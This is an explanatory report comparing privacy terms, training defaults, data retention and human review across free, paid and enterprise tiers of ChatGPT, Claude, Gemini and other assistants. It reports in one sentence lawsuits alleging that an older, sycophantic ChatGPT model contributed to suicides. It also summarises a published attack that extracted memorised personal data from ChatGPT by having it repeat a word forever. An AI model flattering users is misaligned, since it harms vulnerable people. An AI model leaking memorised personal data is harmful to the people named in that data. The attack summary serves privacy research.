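# Safety and privacy protections in free, paid and enterprise AI tiers

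## What separates a free, a paid and an enterprise AI account?

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language by running a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known. Their makers offer each assistant in several tiers, with different prices, features and terms. Some people pay nothing and others pay a monthly fee, while companies, schools and hospitals sign contracts. The tiers differ most visibly in how much a person can use the assistant and which model it runs. They also differ in whether the maker may train future models on what people type, how long it keeps that text and who may read it.

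### The ladder from Free to Enterprise

ChatGPT, for example, offers Free, Go, Plus and Pro as consumer tiers, meaning that individuals sign up for them under standard terms, whether or not they pay. Anyone can use Free, which has allowed unlimited text chats since August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026). Go is a cheap subscription with larger allowances. OpenAI launched it in India in August 2025 and announced its worldwide release in *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Free and Go are ad-supported. Plus has no advertisements and adds stronger reasoning models. Pro is for heavy users and comes in three sizes.

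Organisations buy commercial tiers. OpenAI sells Business by the seat to teams of 2 to 200 people, with a shared workspace and administrator tools. Enterprise customers negotiate a price and get more control, including their own storage rules and a choice of region for their data, as OpenAI's *Pricing* showed in June 2026. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also lists versions for education, healthcare and teachers. Developers pay by usage for the API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. A person can talk to an OpenAI model inside another company's app without a ChatGPT account.

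| ChatGPT tier | US price | Price as of | Kind of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | August 2026 | Consumer |
| Go | $8 a month | January 2026 | Consumer |
| Plus | $20 a month | January 2026 | Consumer |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 a month | September 2026 | Consumer |
| Business, standard seat | $25 a month, or $20 if billed yearly | December 2026 | Commercial |
| Business, premium seat | $125 a month, or $100 if billed yearly | December 2026 | Commercial |
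| Enterprise | Negotiated | June 2026 | Commercial |
| API | By usage | August 2026 | Commercial |

The dates matter because OpenAI often revises its prices. Pro had a single price of $200 in January 2026, but by late September OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed three prices. The Business figures come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing*. Claude is available through Free, Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans and an API. Google offers Gemini for free, through its Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscriptions, and to organisations through Google Workspace and Google Cloud.

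### Consumer terms and commercial terms

Most of these tiers fall under one of two contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, cover both free and paid services for individuals, though Europeans have their own version. They allow OpenAI to use a person's prompts and the model's answers to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. Training is on by default, but a person can opt out by changing a setting or sending a request.

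Payment changes little in this contract. OpenAI may close a free account that has been unused for a year, but it doesn't reserve that right for paid accounts. It also limits its liability to a user to $100 or the amount she paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The limit is $100 for a Free user and $240 for someone who has paid for Plus all year.

Under the commercial contract, by contrast, OpenAI may not use a customer's content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. The May 2025 version of its Services Agreement otherwise lets OpenAI use that content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. The customer also gets a warranty that the service will work as documented, a copy of OpenAI's security audit reports once a year on request, and protection against some copyright claims.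 OpenAI issued a newer version for 2026, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still treat the consumer and commercial agreements as separate contracts.

The commercial contract comes with a data processing agreement, which limits the provider to handling personal data on the customer's instructions. In the agreement that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) calls itself the "data processor", the legal term for a company that handles data on someone else's behalf. Under the consumer terms, OpenAI itself decides how to handle personal data, subject to the law and any settings it gives the user.

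This is why the main difference in privacy is usually between the two contracts, not between free and paid accounts. The clearest sign is whether the company trains on users' conversations by default. According to OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model*, training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro, and off for Business, Enterprise, Edu and the API. A Pro subscriber who pays $500 a month therefore has to turn training off, while it is already off for two colleagues who pay $25 each for Business seats.

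*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division across the industry. Based on the privacy policies of six large American developers, it concluded that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default, while typically excluding enterprise users' data. The paper calls this a "two-tiered system" in which "paying customers" have privacy by default. The term "paying customers" is a little misleading, since millions of people pay for consumer subscriptions that don't include this default.

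Individual teachers sign up for ChatGPT for Teachers under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), which are separate from its consumer and business terms. Under this contract, OpenAI does not train on their chats by default, so teachers get the same default as commercial customers without an employer buying the account.

The customer in a commercial contract is the organisation, though, not the individual user. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that administrators of a business account can open an employee's conversations. If someone signs up alone with a work email address, OpenAI may later move the account under her employer's control. An employee who wants to ask about a medical condition or a labour dispute may have more to fear from her employer reading her conversations than from OpenAI training on them, so a personal account could be more private for her.

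### What happens to a prompt

A prompt is whatever the user sends, such as a question, a file or a photograph. If a Plus subscriber pastes in a letter from her doctor and asks what it means, her app sends the text to OpenAI's servers, along with her internet address, the time and details about her device. The model receives her prompt together with OpenAI's standing instructions and, if she has memory switched on, facts OpenAI has saved from earlier chats.

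OpenAI also monitors for misuse, which means that software or people check traffic for use that breaks the provider's rules. Much misuse monitoring relies on safety classifiers, programs that score a prompt or response for harmful content, usually in real time. Under its US privacy policy of 18 May 2026, OpenAI may monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud, crime and misuse. Its *Europe Terms of Use* mention both automated systems and human review. An ordinary request to explain a doctor's letter should pass these checks, and the model then writes its answer.

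OpenAI then stores the exchange. Retention is how long a provider keeps prompts and responses, whether or not it trains on them. An ordinary chat stays in the subscriber's history until she deletes it, which could be years later.

The provider's staff or contractors may read conversations during that time, a practice called human review. OpenAI says in a help page on its consumer services that they may do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help with support and technical faults, to handle legal matters, or to improve its models. It says it restricts and logs this access. A subscriber who opts out of training removes only the last of these reasons.

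People worry most about training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using examples so that its later answers change. OpenAI first takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), but an opt-out covers only new conversations. If OpenAI has already trained on a doctor's letter, opting out does not undo that. King and colleagues point out that a developer can also erase a chat and keep using a model that learned from it.

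When the subscriber deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days. But OpenAI may keep the text if it has already been separated from her identity, if the law requires it, or if the company needs it for security or to deal with abuse. Courts can also change the timetable, and the help-centre copy of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* includes a notice that recent legal developments may affect retention for certain services.

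A company may keep a chat even if it does not train on it. For example, OpenAI does not train on conversations in Temporary Chat, a ChatGPT mode that leaves no history, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. While the copy exists, someone could read it in an abuse investigation.

OpenAI does not train on chats in Business or Enterprise accounts by default, but it saves them until someone deletes them, according to its teaching site, OpenAI Academy. An Enterprise owner can set a shorter retention period, with a minimum of 90 days. A temporary chat can therefore be deleted sooner than an ordinary Enterprise chat.

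If a developer sends the letter through the API, OpenAI can keep a copy in its abuse-monitoring logs. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI creates these logs by default for all API use, and they can hold prompts, responses and classifier scores. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a threat of harm requires it. Commercial customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), and if OpenAI approves, it does not store their content after processing a request, with stated exceptions. The availability of ZDR now also depends on the model, since Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from businesses that use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

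### Why companies sell different terms

Free users cost money to serve because every answer takes time on expensive chips. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026). OpenAI covers its costs partly from subscriptions, enterprise sales and API fees, and since early 2026 also from advertising. Advertising was then bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar per weekly user, compared with $96 a year from a Go subscriber in the United States. The comparison is crude, since the billion includes paying users and advertisements had not yet reached every country, but it suggests that a typical free user brings in very little money.

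OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations. King and colleagues describe developers who have already collected much of the English-language web and are looking for new text, which gives them a strong incentive to use their own customers' conversations. This may also explain why paying $20 does not change the default, since a programmer's long working session is probably at least as useful for training as a free user's request for a recipe.

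Organisations differ from individual users because they hold other people's information. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that passes personal data to a supplier for processing needs a contract restricting what the supplier does with it. American hospitals have a comparable duty under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and OpenAI offers the agreement they need to ChatGPT for Healthcare and API customers. A hospital could not responsibly put patient records into a service on consumer terms, however good the model was.

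Large customers can also bargain. A company with thousands of seats can threaten to switch providers, and OpenAI offers eligible Enterprise customers custom legal terms. But a two-person firm with no leverage still gets the no-training default under the standard commercial contract, so legal duties seem to better explain that basic promise, and bargaining power the extras that large customers get. An individual has neither those duties nor that bargaining power. If she dislikes a change to the consumer terms, her remedy under those terms is to stop using the service.

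### What a published policy can prove

Nearly everything above comes from documents OpenAI wrote about itself. They are good evidence of what the company has promised and what it has reserved the right to do. The promises have some force because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against a business that breaks its published privacy commitments.

Published terms are much weaker evidence of what a provider does day to day than of what it is allowed to do. OpenAI says that authorised people "may access user content" and gives the reasons, but not whether this happens to one conversation in a thousand or one in ten million. Similarly, "up to 30 days" is an upper limit, and there are no published figures for how often the exceptions to it apply.

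The documents are also scattered and uneven. King and colleagues had to read 28 of them to compare six companies, including six for OpenAI alone, and often found important practices described in a linked FAQ but not in the main privacy policy. For several questions, they could only enter "not specified". Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. Most of their findings describe May 2025, and companies have rewritten many of these pages since. Some pages are also out of date. OpenAI's training page of March 2026 still uses the name ChatGPT Team for what is now the Business tier.

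A policy that merely permits human review of chats doesn't show how much reviewers learn about users, but outside evidence sometimes does. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the material.

OpenAI's data processing agreement lets commercial customers audit the company where data protection law requires it, at most once a year and at the customer's expense. Where the law permits, OpenAI may instead provide a summary of its own audit reports. The results are confidential, so they do not help the public. The consumer terms give individuals no comparable right.

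## Whose conversations are used to train models?

Most large AI companies train their models on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, but do not train on organisations' conversations by default. Paying for a monthly subscription seldom changes this. The main exception is Google's API, where paying developers get different terms from those who use it for free.

### Defaults in late 2026

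In early November 2026, model training was still on by default for ChatGPT's consumer tiers and off by default for its commercial tiers. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* does not list the Go plan among those with training on, but OpenAI may train on content from any of its services for individuals, so training is presumably on by default for Go too.

Anthropic also treats its free and paid consumer tiers alike. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* said the company trains on chats from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user allows it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls this permission an opt-out, because Anthropic may train on the chats unless the user disables the setting.

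Whether Google trains on conversations in its Gemini app depends on a setting called Keep activity. Martisiute's *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026) reported in July that the setting was on by default. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of October 2026 covers both free users and subscribers to Google's AI plans. Google promises not to train on prompts sent through an employer's Workspace account without the employer's permission.

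Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed Google to use prompts and answers from the unpaid service to improve its products, but not those from the paid service. Google warned developers not to send confidential or personal information to the unpaid service. A later version of the terms also counts AI Studio, Google's free testing site, as a paid service if the developer's account has access to a project with active billing, so a developer can get the paid-service terms there without paying for that use.

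Microsoft currently has two versions of its consumer Copilot app. In the updated version, released on 18 August 2026, Microsoft does not use prompts, responses or files to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such assistants. That wording would still allow it to train smaller models, such as safety classifiers. In the older version, Microsoft still trains by default on the conversations of signed-in adults, except those who use Copilot inside Word and similar programs with a Microsoft 365 Personal or Family subscription. These subscribers therefore used to get a better default than other users, but the updated app now gives it to everyone.

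By contrast, GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, began using individual users' prompts and code to train AI models after 24 April 2026, according to Windows Report's *GitHub Copilot Will Learn From Your Prompts and Code*. This applied to users of free and paid individual plans unless they opted out, but not to Business and Enterprise customers. Microsoft's policy for individuals therefore varies by product.

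Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023, updated November 2025) says that Meta may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would begin training on Europeans' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI, but that users could opt out. In June 2026, BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?* found a meaningful opt-out only in certain regions.

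*Does Grok train on your data?*, from the same BAA Atlas tracker, lists training as on by default for xAI's Grok, with an opt-out. The tracker is anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than a provider's own terms. But it is consistent with TechRadar's earlier report, *X is now using your posts (and more) to train its Grok*, that the social network X had added a pre-ticked box giving permission for training.

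| Service and tier | Training default | Does paying as an individual change it? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | On | No | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare; API | Off | Commercial | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | On unless the user refuses | No | Anthropic, June 2026; Wheeler, August 2025 |
| Gemini app, free and subscription | On for adults | No | Google, October 2026; Martisiute, July 2026 |
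| Gemini in Workspace | Off | Commercial | Google, October 2026 |
| Gemini API, unpaid | On | Yes, payment turns it off | Google, May 2024 |
| Gemini API, paid | Off | Yes | Google, May 2024 |
| Copilot, updated consumer app | Off for foundation models | No, off for everyone | Microsoft, September 2026 |
| Copilot, older consumer app | On for signed-in adults | Yes, for Copilot inside Microsoft 365 apps | Microsoft, December 2026 |
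| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | On | No | Windows Report, April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot Business, Enterprise | Off | Commercial | Windows Report, April 2026 |
| Meta AI | On | No paid tier compared | Meta, November 2025; BAA Atlas, June 2026 |
| Grok | On | No paid tier compared | BAA Atlas, June 2026 |

In 2025, Perplexity and Mistral followed the usual pattern of training on individuals' conversations unless the user opted out, and excluding those of enterprise customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a free assistant, also reserved the right to train on prompts. All three may have changed their terms since.

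Whether a company trains on someone's conversations can depend more on where they live than on what they pay. Google's 2024 terms gave developers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland the paid service's data protections even when they paid nothing. In the older Copilot app, Microsoft does not train on the conversations of users in Brazil, most of China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam.

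### The six-company comparison

King and colleagues' comparison of American privacy policies shows how hard it can be to find out even a simple default. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect the documents a new user would see.

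The researchers then labelled each relevant passage in the documents by the practice it described. Most labels came from the principles in California's main privacy law. Others came from European law, and they added new ones for practices specific to AI, such as training on chats. They worked by hand because they did not trust language models to label the passages accurately, and a second team member reviewed each person's labels.

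King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default, but their evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. For Amazon, they relied on the notice inside the chatbot. They recorded a clear way to opt out at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not at Amazon or Meta, yet they contradict this in the main text, where they write that Google, like Meta, offered no clear route. Under Google's current notice, Gemini users can opt out by turning off Keep activity, which stops training on future chats unless they send feedback.

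The study also found that four of the six companies seemed to train on children's chats. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not explain how they treated teenagers' chats, and the researchers inferred that all three probably trained on them by default. However, Amazon allowed accounts for teenagers according to the study's text but not according to its summary table, so the count of four is uncertain. Microsoft collected data from under-18s but did not train on it. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not check ages at sign-up.

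Some of these findings are now out of date. The finding that all six train by default no longer holds for Microsoft's updated app. OpenAI now lets parents control whether it may train on conversations from a teenager's ChatGPT account that is linked to theirs.

The paper's broader conclusion about a two-tiered system has held up better. Its recommendations distinguish between businesses and the public, as most current defaults still do.

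### How the defaults changed

OpenAI once used API data for training too, unless the customer opted out. Since 1 March 2023, it has trained on API data only if the organisation opts in. It announced the change in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* (2023), as one of several made after listening to developers. It continued to train on consumer ChatGPT conversations by default. Organisations that opt in can share API data from a single project or from the whole organisation.

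Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) that it would start training on data from signed-in consumers, though not yet from those in the EEA. By December 2026, the EEA was no longer on the list of places excluded from training for the older Copilot app.

Anthropic's change in 2025 was more striking because its previous policy had been stricter than its competitors'. It had trained on consumer chats only if users explicitly opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published in late August, changed this for Free, Pro and Max accounts, including their use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's business, government, education and API services kept their existing terms. The deadline for existing users was originally 28 September, but Anthropic moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

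After that date, users had to accept or refuse training before they could continue using Claude. The new policy applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. Allowing training also extended storage from 30 days to five years.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It said the data would help its systems detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. It also expected the data to help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning.

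Critics objected to the design of the screen. Connie Loizos of TechCrunch noted in August 2025 that it had a large "Accept" button and, below it, a much smaller training switch that Anthropic had turned on by default. A hurried user could accept the new terms without noticing that she had also agreed to training. This makes the screen a poor way to find out whether users want their conversations used for training, whether or not it meets the legal standard for consent.

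In Anthropic's defence, the pop-up showed the choice to every existing user, who might never have found a setting in a menu, and users could change their answer later. But a Pro subscriber who had chosen Claude partly for its privacy lost the old default while paying for the same plan. To get the same protection back, she had to notice the switch and turn it off.

### What an opt-out does

An opt-out usually covers only new conversations. A company could also remove older conversations that it has collected but not yet used for training, but an opt-out cannot undo training that has already finished.

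In 2024, Microsoft said that opting out would exclude a consumer's "past, present, and future" data from training, according to Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024). By December 2026, Microsoft promised only to exclude future conversations, according to its page on the older Copilot app. Anthropic gives users some control over earlier chats, since it does not use deleted conversations for future training.

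If a ChatGPT user rates an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. For example, if a user discusses her divorce and later gives a thumbs-up to a dinner recipe in the same chat, OpenAI may train on the discussion of her divorce too.

Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates an answer, and may train on it after removing the link to the user's account. When a Gemini user submits feedback, Google may also collect their chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files, even if the Keep activity setting is off. In Workspace, Google promises not to use feedback to train the generative models behind the service, and Microsoft makes a similar promise for its updated consumer Copilot.

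There are other exceptions. If Anthropic flags a conversation for safety review, it may use that conversation to train the models its safety team relies on. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has turned training off in their personal account. OpenAI says it needs this data to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Google can turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services, whatever settings the user chooses.

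A person may also have to change more than one setting to opt out of training. ChatGPT's main training control does not cover the additional data that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can take from a user's programming environment. Voice mode has its own control. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to opt out separately in each browser.

Opting out of training can also mean losing features. A ChatGPT user can turn training off and keep her chat history. If a Gemini user turns off Keep activity, her new chats no longer appear in her saved activity, and she loses the connection to Google Workspace and Gemini's remote browser tasks. A Gemini subscriber may therefore have to allow training to use features she subscribed for. Users can keep a single conversation out of training with a temporary chat in Gemini or ChatGPT, or an incognito chat in Claude, as long as they don't rate an answer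 or save the chat.

### How much the default matters

King and colleagues argue that most people will keep the default unless the choice is prominent and easy, but they did not measure how many do. Older experiments suggest the effect of defaults can be large. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked people online whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, while 96% were counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to say no.

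That comparison changed the wording as well as the default, so it does not isolate the effect of doing nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) ran a similar test in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, using a hypothetical question about organ donation. They found that 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, which is much closer to the opt-out result.

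The same might not be true of AI training, because people may feel differently about their chats than about organ donation. The providers do not state on their policy pages how many users opt out. The best evidence would be a trial of a consent screen with no preselected answer and two equally prominent buttons. Anthropic could have provided this evidence in 2025 if it had designed its consent screen that way and published the results.

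The wording of the choice probably matters too. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", so refusing can feel selfish. King and colleagues regard this as an attempt to make users feel guilty. The label also mentions a benefit to everyone but no risk to the person whose conversations OpenAI uses.

### Can a model repeat someone's conversation?

A model can memorise passages from its training data and later reproduce them word for word, even though it does not normally keep a searchable copy of that data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted such passages from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it often stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of which exactly matched pages on the internet. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised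 passages for about $200 in API fees. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

This was a deliberate attack on an old model, so an ordinary user would be far less likely to see such text. The researchers also matched the outputs to web pages, not to other people's chats. The experiment shows that a widely used assistant could leak private details from its training data, but it doesn't show how often one would leak a customer's conversation.

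*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that models were more likely to memorise text that occurred many times in the training data, and that larger models memorised more. A model is therefore probably less likely to memorise a letter that someone pastes into one chat than a paragraph that appears on thousands of websites, but it still could.

Companies try to reduce the risk by removing personal information before training. Microsoft says the information it removes for the older Copilot app includes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. King and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the details of a conversation can identify someone. In their example, a chat could reveal both a person's HIV diagnosis and how she became infected, which together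 are more sensitive than the diagnosis alone.

### The case for using consumer conversations

The providers argue that training on real conversations makes their models better for everyone. OpenAI says it helps make ChatGPT more accurate, capable and safe. In its 2024 announcement, Microsoft said that consumer data was broader and more diverse than its other training data. Copilot could, for instance, learn local references and colloquial phrases, and could learn from ratings which answers people found useful.

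Much of this is plausible. Test questions written by a company's staff will miss much of what people ask, especially in languages the staff do not speak. Safety systems also need realistic examples. A classifier trained on few ordinary conversations about medicines may mistake a worried parent's question about an overdose for a request for help poisoning someone.

But the providers do not say how much of the improvement comes from consumer chats, or how much of it they would lose if they asked permission first. Anthropic built a successful assistant while training on consumer chats only with explicit permission. Its later decision to change this policy suggests that it thought the extra data was valuable, but not that a good assistant requires it.

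If only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users volunteered, OpenAI would still have conversations from about 10 million people. But the volunteers might differ from other users, which would weaken the diversity benefit that Microsoft describes. A company could partly correct for this by inviting more people whose groups or languages were missing, or by paying them to take part.

The argument from public benefit is also hard to reconcile with the exemption for businesses. A company with Enterprise accounts gets a model that consumers' conversations may have improved, but its own conversations are not used for training unless it opts in. There are good reasons to exempt businesses, such as client confidentiality and trade secrets, but individuals also type confidential things into ChatGPT, including their medical histories and other people's secrets.

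## How long are conversations kept, and who can read them?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, on their most expensive consumer tiers as well as their free ones. Opting out of training does not shorten this period. Commercial contracts offer more control over storage, but give most of that control to the organisation.

### Ordinary, deleted and temporary chats

In a ChatGPT workspace, an organisation's retention policy can remove a conversation even if the user hasn't deleted it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it. Deleting a chat removes it from the account immediately, and OpenAI then has the usual 30 days to clear it from its systems.

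Deleting a chat doesn't always delete the files uploaded to it. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately, in a part of the account called Library or Space, so someone who uploads a scan of her doctor's letter may have to delete both the chat and the saved copy.

In 2025, Anthropic announced a 30-day storage period for Claude users who refuse to let their chats be used for training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the 30 days begin when a user deletes a conversation, and any conversation she doesn't delete stays in her history. The five-year period for users who allow training applies to a de-identified copy in Anthropic's training systems, which lacks the details that link it to the user.

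As of May 2026, Google was the only one of the three that deleted chats automatically by default. It deleted Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. If the user turned off the Keep activity setting, Google stored new chats for 72 hours.

Temporary chats last for 72 hours in Gemini and up to 30 days in ChatGPT. Google says it needs that time to answer the user, using the last 24 hours of chat as context, and to protect the service and the public. Neither company explains why the periods differ.

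When a user starts a temporary chat in ChatGPT, she chooses whether it may draw on ChatGPT's existing memories of her, but the chat cannot add to them, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. If she uses a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for longer than 30 days. If she saves the chat, it is stored like an ordinary one and her usual training setting applies.

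The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules as of late 2026 and Google's as of May 2026.

| Kind of chat | ChatGPT consumer tiers | Claude consumer tiers | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default |
| Deleted | Up to 30 days more | Up to 30 days more | Leaves the user's activity, but reviewed copies stay |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (stated for commercial tiers) | 72 hours |
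| Copy for training or review | De-identified, no stated limit | De-identified, up to 5 years | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed it |
| Flagged as a violation | No stated limit | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years if reviewed, longer if security requires it |

Commercial tiers don't necessarily keep conversations for less time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Claude's team and enterprise plans work the same way as its consumer plans, keeping chats until someone deletes them and then giving Anthropic 30 days to remove them. But Anthropic normally deletes API traffic automatically within 30 days of receiving it. This is probably because a developer's software usually keeps its own record of a conversation, so the provider has no chat history to maintain.

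### Copies that outlast a deletion

Google may keep a Gemini chat for up to three years if a human reviewer has read it, even if the user deletes her copy the next day. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This makes it harder for a reviewer to learn whose chat it is, but also means that deleting the chat from the account does not delete the reviewed copy.

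OpenAI can also keep training copies of deleted ChatGPT conversations if it has already separated the copies from the user's account. Its May 2026 privacy policy sets no time limit on keeping them. Anthropic sets a five-year limit and makes a stronger promise about deletion, because it won't use a deleted chat to train future models, although a training run already under way will still include the chat. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, understands Anthropic's policy to mean that deletion overrides the five-year period.

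The longest stated retention periods are for safety. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A score reveals much less than the conversation, but it could still record that software once associated an account with, say, weapons or fraud. Anthropic gives no shorter period for chats that its software flags by mistake, so a novelist's murder scene that sets off a classifier could be kept for two years.

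These periods are the same for free users and enterprise customers, which is unusual for rules in this area. There is also a reasonable case for them, because a provider that deleted everything after a month would struggle to recognise a fraudster who came back under a new name, or to notice a pattern that took half a year to develop. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it reserves the right to keep banned content, but it doesn't say for how long.

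Feedback has its own retention period. Anthropic keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up or a bug report for five years on both consumer and commercial tiers. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years.

### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has people read consumer chats to improve its models. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts and rate ChatGPT's replies. Cox had seen leaked documents, including instruction guides and internal messages, as well as the rating system and some of the prompts.

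A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard and reads what a real user typed, which can include a whole conversation. She summarises what she thinks the user wanted, then rates and criticises a set of answers that ChatGPT generated. This work is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews of users who may be planning to hurt someone.

The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which describes how the person has used ChatGPT before and can include where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first passes conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that looks for personal information and removes it. OpenAI says the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. For example, it might remove a patient's name and hospital number from a medical letter but leave a rare diagnosis. If the memory summary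 also mentions a small town, a neighbour could have enough information to recognise the patient.

Meta's contractors saw identifying details, including real names, according to *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025). Even if a company hides usernames, it cannot stop users from naming themselves in what they write.

The work has a good purpose. According to the guides that Cox saw, contractors are supposed to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter users and agree with them, and to stop it from presenting itself as human. Several lawsuits allege that an older, more sycophantic model contributed to suicides. People can probably spot flattery that an automated test would miss. But OpenAI could do the same work with chats from people who knew that strangers would read them. In some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the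 contents to itself, so at least some of them did not know that other people would read their chats.

OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to estimate how likely a contractor is to read a particular person's chat. Purely as an illustration, if 500 contractors each read 50 conversations every working day, they would read 125,000 a week, or one for every 8,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Over a year they would read about 6 million, which would cover roughly one user in 160 if every conversation came from a different person. A regular user would therefore have a non-negligible chance of having a chat read over several years, even though the chance for any single chat would be tiny.

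How exposed users are depends on their training setting and type of contract. Under OpenAI's rules, the prompts should come from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts that have training on, and from any organisation that has chosen to share its data. A Pro subscriber who has never changed her settings is as exposed as a Free user who also hasn't, and more exposed than a Free user who has opted out.

People may still read commercial customers' conversations, but by default they don't do so routinely to improve the product. OpenAI employees may read business data under certain conditions that vary by service, and the company may also run that data through automated classifiers, according to a guide from Usercentrics, a company that sells privacy software.

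### How clearly providers tell users

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI's help page on consumer data explains why people may access chats and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want someone to review. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but few people would look there before typing.

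Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that this applies to users who turn on a setting, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers before the review. Existing users did not have to turn the setting on themselves, because it was already on in the pop-up Anthropic showed them in 2025.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. He examined policies, help pages, settings and on-screen warnings, and found that all five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini had a warning in the chat interface. He did not audit what the companies do with the data, so his study doesn't show how often anyone reads a chat.

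A company that removes usernames from conversations may still have to tell users who will receive them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore had to tell European users this before any contractor saw a prompt.

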